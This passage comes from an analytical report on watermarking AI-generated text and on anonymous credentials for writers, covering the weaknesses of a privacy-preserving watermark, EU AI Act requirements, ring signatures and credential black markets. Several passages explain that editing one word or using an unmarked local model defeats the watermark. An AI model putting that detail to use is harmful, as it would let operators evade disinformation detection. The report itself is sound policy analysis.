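| 52 | 38 | 97% |

After a year, the observer can be fairly sure that the dissident uses this provider's model, although the mark doesn't reveal the account. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their method doesn't protect someone who uses it without limit. Some surveys solve a similar problem by giving each person one random answer and repeating it every time. That wouldn't work here, because a pen name whose columns were all green would stand out from human writers, whose texts mix both colours.

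Evidence accumulates against propagandists in the same way. Researchers could test 52 posts from a suspected network together, as long as the operators used the marked model and left the text unedited. But an editor who received one article by a fake journalist would learn almost nothing from its colour, and a fact-checker would learn just as little about whether a particular false story was machine-written.

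Small edits also defeat RGS. Changing one word in the part of the text that the software checks gives the text a new colour, which is green half the time, as in any unmarked text. If 20% of the texts on a forum were marked and writers edited half of those, the estimated share would be 10%. Han and Hashimoto suggest ways to make the colour survive minor edits but haven't yet built them in.

They expect people to be less inclined to evade the watermark because it reveals so little about any one person. That is plausible for someone who objects to surveillance, but they didn't test it, and many people edit text for other reasons. The count would also miss an operator who uses an unmarked local model. RGS is therefore better suited to measuring, for example, how much AI text appears in peer reviews than to finding deliberate deception.

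### Would it satisfy EU law?

RGS probably wouldn't satisfy the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires an AI system's outputs to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues interpret this to mean that providers must let people check whether particular content came from their system. The Code also requires companies to demonstrate low error rates and robustness to changes such as replaced words and paraphrasing. At ε = 1, a checker that treated green as a positive result would wrongly flag half of all unmarked texts and miss 27% of marked ones.

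A provider that chose a weak signal on purpose would find it hard to plead technical limits, though it could argue that the law requires reliability only "as far as this is technically feasible" and that the Code accepts lower reliability for chatbot text. It could also argue that the Code allows new marking techniques, but these must perform at least as well as the existing ones. It couldn't rely on an AI-text detector to make up for the weak signal, because the Code described such detectors as too immature in June 2026. Results from Desai and colleagues suggest that this assessment may already be out of date.

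A better version of RGS would face the same conflict, because the conflict follows from the privacy guarantee. For any test of the mark, the share of marked texts it catches can be at most *e*^ε times the share of the same model's unmarked texts it wrongly flags. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a test can catch no more than 2.7% of marked texts. To catch 80%, which is about what OpenAI's textGrain achieves on 200 tokens, ε would have to be at least 4.4. A flag could then raise the probability that a text had the mark from 10% to 90%, so the writer would have lost most of her privacy.

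A provider could still use RGS for translations, which are exempt from the duty. It could then estimate how many published texts were its translations while revealing little about any one exile's statement. It would first have to separate translations from other requests. The estimates would probably also be less accurate, because a translator has fewer choices of wording than an essayist.

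## Can anonymous writers be trusted without giving their names?

Anonymous writers can show that they are real people, or that they belong to a certain group, without giving their names. Neither fact proves that a story is true, so a serious accusation usually needs a newsroom to check it and publish it under the newsroom's name. Cryptographic credentials are better suited to limiting fake accounts, although people have sold and rented theirs.

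Any design for trusting anonymous writers has to prevent a hostile state from using it to identify the writer and a single operator from using it to pose as many people.

### Proving that a writer is a person

An anonymous credential lets its holder prove cryptographically that they have some property, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. *OrionLink* (2026) defines it as a credential that a person obtains from an issuer and can later prove they hold, without anyone being able to link one use to another.

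Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, apply this to the property of being a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, after checking an identity document, a biometric such as an iris scan, or the word of people it already trusts. In a simple version, the credential works like this:

1. The writer's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key.
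2. The issuer checks that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before, and adds her public key to a list.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone proves that it holds the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. This is called a zero-knowledge proof.
4. Her phone also calculates a pseudonym for that forum and proves that it did so correctly.

The pseudonym comes from a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

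pseudonym = *H*(secret key, name of the service)

If a writer tries to join the same forum again, she gets the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. On another service she gets a different pseudonym, and nobody can link the two, even if both services and the issuer pool their records.

A proof that a writer holds a credential hides her among everyone with a credential from the same issuer, which could be millions of people. It doesn't hide her internet address or her writing style. Timing can also expose her. If an issuer enrols only one person in a morning and a new verified account appears on a forum two minutes later, it's easy to guess whose account it is.

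A seized phone is more dangerous. Anyone who extracts the secret key can put it into the formula with each forum's name and find every account the writer has. A dissident could have years of posts on several services linked to her at once.

A limit of one pseudonym per service also causes trouble for a dissident who posts under a known pen name and wants to publish an unsigned leak on the same platform. Adler and colleagues say a platform could allow each person, for example, three verified accounts that nobody can link. This would also give each propagandist three accounts.

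### Tokens from a state identity wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital wallet that holds their official identity data. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes using it to produce anonymous tokens. The wallet shows an issuer that it holds a valid identity, without disclosing the person's name. The issuer then signs a batch of tokens "blind", like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The person's browser uses up one token at each website that asks for one. The website can check the signature, but the issuer can't link the token to that person.

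So even a state that issued the identity and ran the token service would learn at most that she had collected tokens, not where she had used them. The tokens also don't create a lasting pseudonym. If her browser deletes them after use, someone who seizes her phone can't use a key to work out which old accounts were hers, though her saved passwords may reveal them.

Porcelli acknowledges that the website still receives a writer's internet address unless she uses Tor, and that the limit on tokens per person will hold only once wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym with the issuer. Until then, one person might be able to collect tokens under several pseudonyms.

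### Signing as one of a group

A personhood credential wouldn't help the official much. Readers of her account want to know whether she works at the ministry, and the credential would show only that she is a person, which a propagandist could also prove.

A group signature could show that a writer works for a ministry without giving her name. A manager enrols the members of a group and gives each a signing key. Anyone can then check that some member signed a text, but only an opening authority, often the manager, can find out which one. This power exists to deal with abuse. If the ministry ran the scheme for its staff, it could open her signature the same day. If an outside body held the power, a court could order it to open that signature and all her others. Splitting the power among organisations in several countries would make this harder, but it would still leave a way to unmask her.

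With a ring signature, no authority can reveal who signed. The cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced the idea in the 2001 paper *How to Leak a Secret*, in which a cabinet member wants to leak a story to a journalist. If she were one of 50 suspects, she would need only her own secret key and the public keys of the other 49, who wouldn't have to agree or even know. Her signature would show that one of the 50 had signed the account, but each would still have a 2% chance of being the author.

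Signing this way would reveal little more about her, since the facts already point to those 50 people. It would also answer a spokesman's claim that no such official existed. But it works only if all 50 have public keys, perhaps for signing official documents. If only eight had keys, her signature would raise the probability that she was the writer from 2% to 12.5%. Even if all 50 had keys, the ministry could check its logs for anyone who had recently downloaded the other 49.

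An outsider can't sign as a member of the group, but one member could sign ten letters and make them look like the work of ten officials. Linkable ring signatures prevent this by adding a tag that stays the same each time a person signs. Readers can then count the signers, but they can also tell which texts came from the same person.

Services don't need an opening authority just to keep out abusive users. Porcelli cites Nymble, an earlier system that let websites block anonymous users without learning who they were. An opening authority is useful mainly to someone who wants to punish the writer, whether that is a court pursuing a fraudster or a ministry pursuing a whistleblower.

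### When a newsroom vouches for the writer

The official could instead ask a newspaper to vouch for her. Many newsrooms accept material through SecureDrop, free software maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. A source connects through Tor and uploads files without having to give a name or an email address. She receives a random codename, which she uses to return and read the journalists' questions. The journalists open the files on a computer that stays offline.

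They can then ask her for the audit's reference number, compare her account with other records and look for a second source. If the account holds up, the newspaper publishes it under its own name. It can check the exact date of the audit without printing it.

The newspaper can also attach a signed C2PA record to a PDF of the account. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that trust in such a record depends on trust in the signer. A newspaper's name at the top of a page also relies on readers' trust in the newspaper, which CopyCop exploits with its fake news sites.

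A newsroom can also expose a source by mistake. In 2017, a reporter for *The Intercept* showed the U.S. government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed it. An internal audit found that six people had done so, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the publication from her work computer. She received a sentence of more than five years. The journalists' copy had reduced the anonymity set to six, so investigators could identify her without the journalists naming her.

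The official's newspaper should therefore describe the evidence to the ministry when it asks for comment, rather than send the document. It should also describe her carefully, because "a senior official who attended the March meeting" would impress readers but might fit only three people. If the journalists never learn her name, nobody can force them to reveal it.

An operator who wants to pose as many different sources has to deceive editors one at a time. This is slow, but possible if the editors don't check, as the Iranian operators showed with their invented journalists.

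A rights group could meet a dissident who writes a weekly column, confirm their identity once, and publish a statement that a certain public key belongs to them. The dissident would sign every column with the matching secret key, so readers could recognise an impostor's column by its missing signature. The group could then destroy its notes, although its staff would still remember who they met.

### Recording how a text was written

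Some tools record the writing process as evidence that a person wrote the text. Grammarly's Authorship feature, for example, tracks which passages a writer typed, pasted or generated with AI, and can replay the session. This may help a falsely accused student, but it is a bad choice for the official.

Her record would contain the sentences she deleted, such as the one with the exact date, and the times she worked. It might also show her typing rhythm, which can help identify her. If she pasted in a version a model had reworded, the record would show that too. The record would be weak evidence in any case, because a propagandist can retype a model's text from another screen or use software that imitates typing.

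The table applies the two tests to each design.

| Design | Could a hostile state identify the writer? | Could one operator pose as many people? |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | Not from the proof, but it could with her secret key | Only with other people's credentials or a dishonest issuer |
| Wallet tokens | Not from the token, but perhaps from her internet address | Perhaps, until wallets limit each person to one pseudonym with the issuer |
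| Group signature | Yes, if it controls or can compel the opening authority | A member could, unless signatures are linkable |
| Ring signature | Not from the signature, though it shows which group to search | A member could, unless signatures are linkable |
| Newsroom or rights group | Yes, if it obtains what the organisation knows | Only by deceiving editors or running a fake newsroom |
| Record of the writing process | Yes, if it obtains the record | Yes, by retyping or simulating typing |

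### What happened when people used these systems

The best-documented failure is Idena, a cryptocurrency network that tried to give each person exactly one account. Every one to three weeks, all its users had to solve picture puzzles at the same time, because one person could hardly solve several sets at once. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that this kept out bots between August 2019 and May 2022. But the network paid people $2 to $14 for each session of about half an hour, and operators began paying users to solve the puzzles and hand over their account keys. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, including about 19% controlled by just three of them.

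Idena discouraged people from selling their accounts outright by locking up part of each user's earnings. A seller could withdraw those earnings after a sale, which would cancel the account. Operators therefore rented accounts and kept paying the owners to come back for each session. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens, which makes their description of its failure more convincing.

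World, the largest system, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's faces and irises. World says it has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli, up from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind it. *Personhood credentials* had two OpenAI employees among its lead authors, though it says it doesn't endorse World or any other system.

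World's credentials have been for sale since before its official launch. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China, where World didn't operate, were getting them from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company said the sales involved verified accounts, not iris scans. It acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures (The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market*, 2023). ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, has since alleged that a black market in accounts has undermined the project's purpose (EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*).

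Governments have objected as well. In November 2025, Biometric Update reported a shutdown in Thailand. In January 2026, it reported that a money-laundering investigation there had extended to World.

Services can counter rented accounts by checking people's faces again later, but this can create another sensitive record. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design in which a sealed part of a cloud server receives the raw face images and signs the result. World has a separate face check that runs on the user's phone.

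In October 2026, World released a tool that lets people on Zoom calls prove they are human, and it is offering to put Orbs in its clients' offices, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). If the official's ministry installed an Orb, her credential might still be unlinkable, but her managers could see who refused the scan.

### A thousand accounts and one lie

If each person can get only one credential, an operator who wants 1,000 verified accounts needs 1,000 people, or 1,000 stolen or rented credentials. At the reported price of $30 each, 1,000 credentials would cost $30,000. Renting them at the rates Idena paid its users would cost $2,000 to $14,000 a session, and a government can easily afford either amount.

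The limit is more useful after the accounts start to misbehave. Platforms quickly removed almost 200 accounts belonging to the Chinese operators described earlier. The operators' staff can open 200 more if platforms don't require credentials, but if they do, each ban reduces the number of accounts the staff can still open. Using their own credentials, 300 staff could have opened only 300 accounts on a platform that accepted one issuer, or 900 on a platform that accepted three.

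However, a lie doesn't always need many accounts to spread. The fake audio clip about La Paz's water supply spread because real people repeated it. Adler and colleagues accept that someone can still post disinformation from one verified account, but argue that it won't spread as well without other accounts to amplify it. That is probably true of an unknown account, but not of one that already has many followers, as the Rybar tweets showed.

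A credential could even make some lies more believable. The "Dr Manuel Godsin" account could have carried an accurate badge showing that a real person ran it, but the badge wouldn't have shown that this person was a doctor, was called Godsin or had written the articles. Porcelli, too, notes that a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

### Who could be shut out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and an exile's government may have cancelled their passport. Adler and colleagues respond that services should accept credentials from several issuers, including some that don't rely on documents. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings that limit each person to one credential because nobody can attend two parties at once.

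An exile in a safe country could go to such a party, but a dissident at home might find the police watching the door. Having acquaintances vouch for people carries a similar risk, because the issuer could end up with a record of who knows whom.

Issuers that check identity documents can leak them. In September 2026, Torpey mentioned in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* that 153 million driving licences had gone on sale after a breach at an identity-verification company. Adler and colleagues say that an issuer can record that someone has used an ID number without recording which credential that person received. A thief, or a government with a court order, could then learn who had enrolled but not what they had written.

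A government that issues credentials could deny them to its critics or create thousands of false ones for its propagandists, even if it stores less data. Adler and colleagues recognise both dangers and recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. But if a platform stops accepting a dishonest government's credentials, it also shuts out the dissidents who have no others.

Proponents respond to the trade in credentials by arguing that a limit of one per person makes each credential scarce and expensive, and that short expiry dates and repeated checks make a stolen one less useful. Idena used repeated checks, and operators rented credentials instead of buying them because the system paid cash rewards. A credential without rewards would attract less of this trade, but a propaganda agency would still have other reasons to pay for one.

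The most serious danger for writers may be that services start refusing everyone without a credential. Adler and colleagues say people without credentials are less likely to be excluded if credentials only unlock extra features. But they also predict that when trustworthy people verify their AI agents, unverified agents will start to look suspicious. The same could happen to unverified writers. Adler and colleagues warn that readers might discount these writers or call their work disinformation. Porcelli's proposal goes further by having websites require a token even from readers.

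Governments already require some checks. Turkey, for example, adopted a rule that social networks must verify users' ages and bar children under 15 (Buza and Taha, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Supporters of anonymous credentials can fairly reply that these would reveal far less than the usual alternative. In the American states that require age checks, one company serves over 60% of the sites that carry them out, and Porcelli notes that it often asks for a face photo, a government ID and the site the person wants to visit. The supporters' argument is good where a service would otherwise demand an ID, but not where it now demands nothing.

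A platform could avoid much of the harm by letting anyone post but counting likes, votes and reports only from people verified by a credential, once per person. The official could then publish without a credential, and 1,000 unverified accounts couldn't get her account taken down by reporting it.
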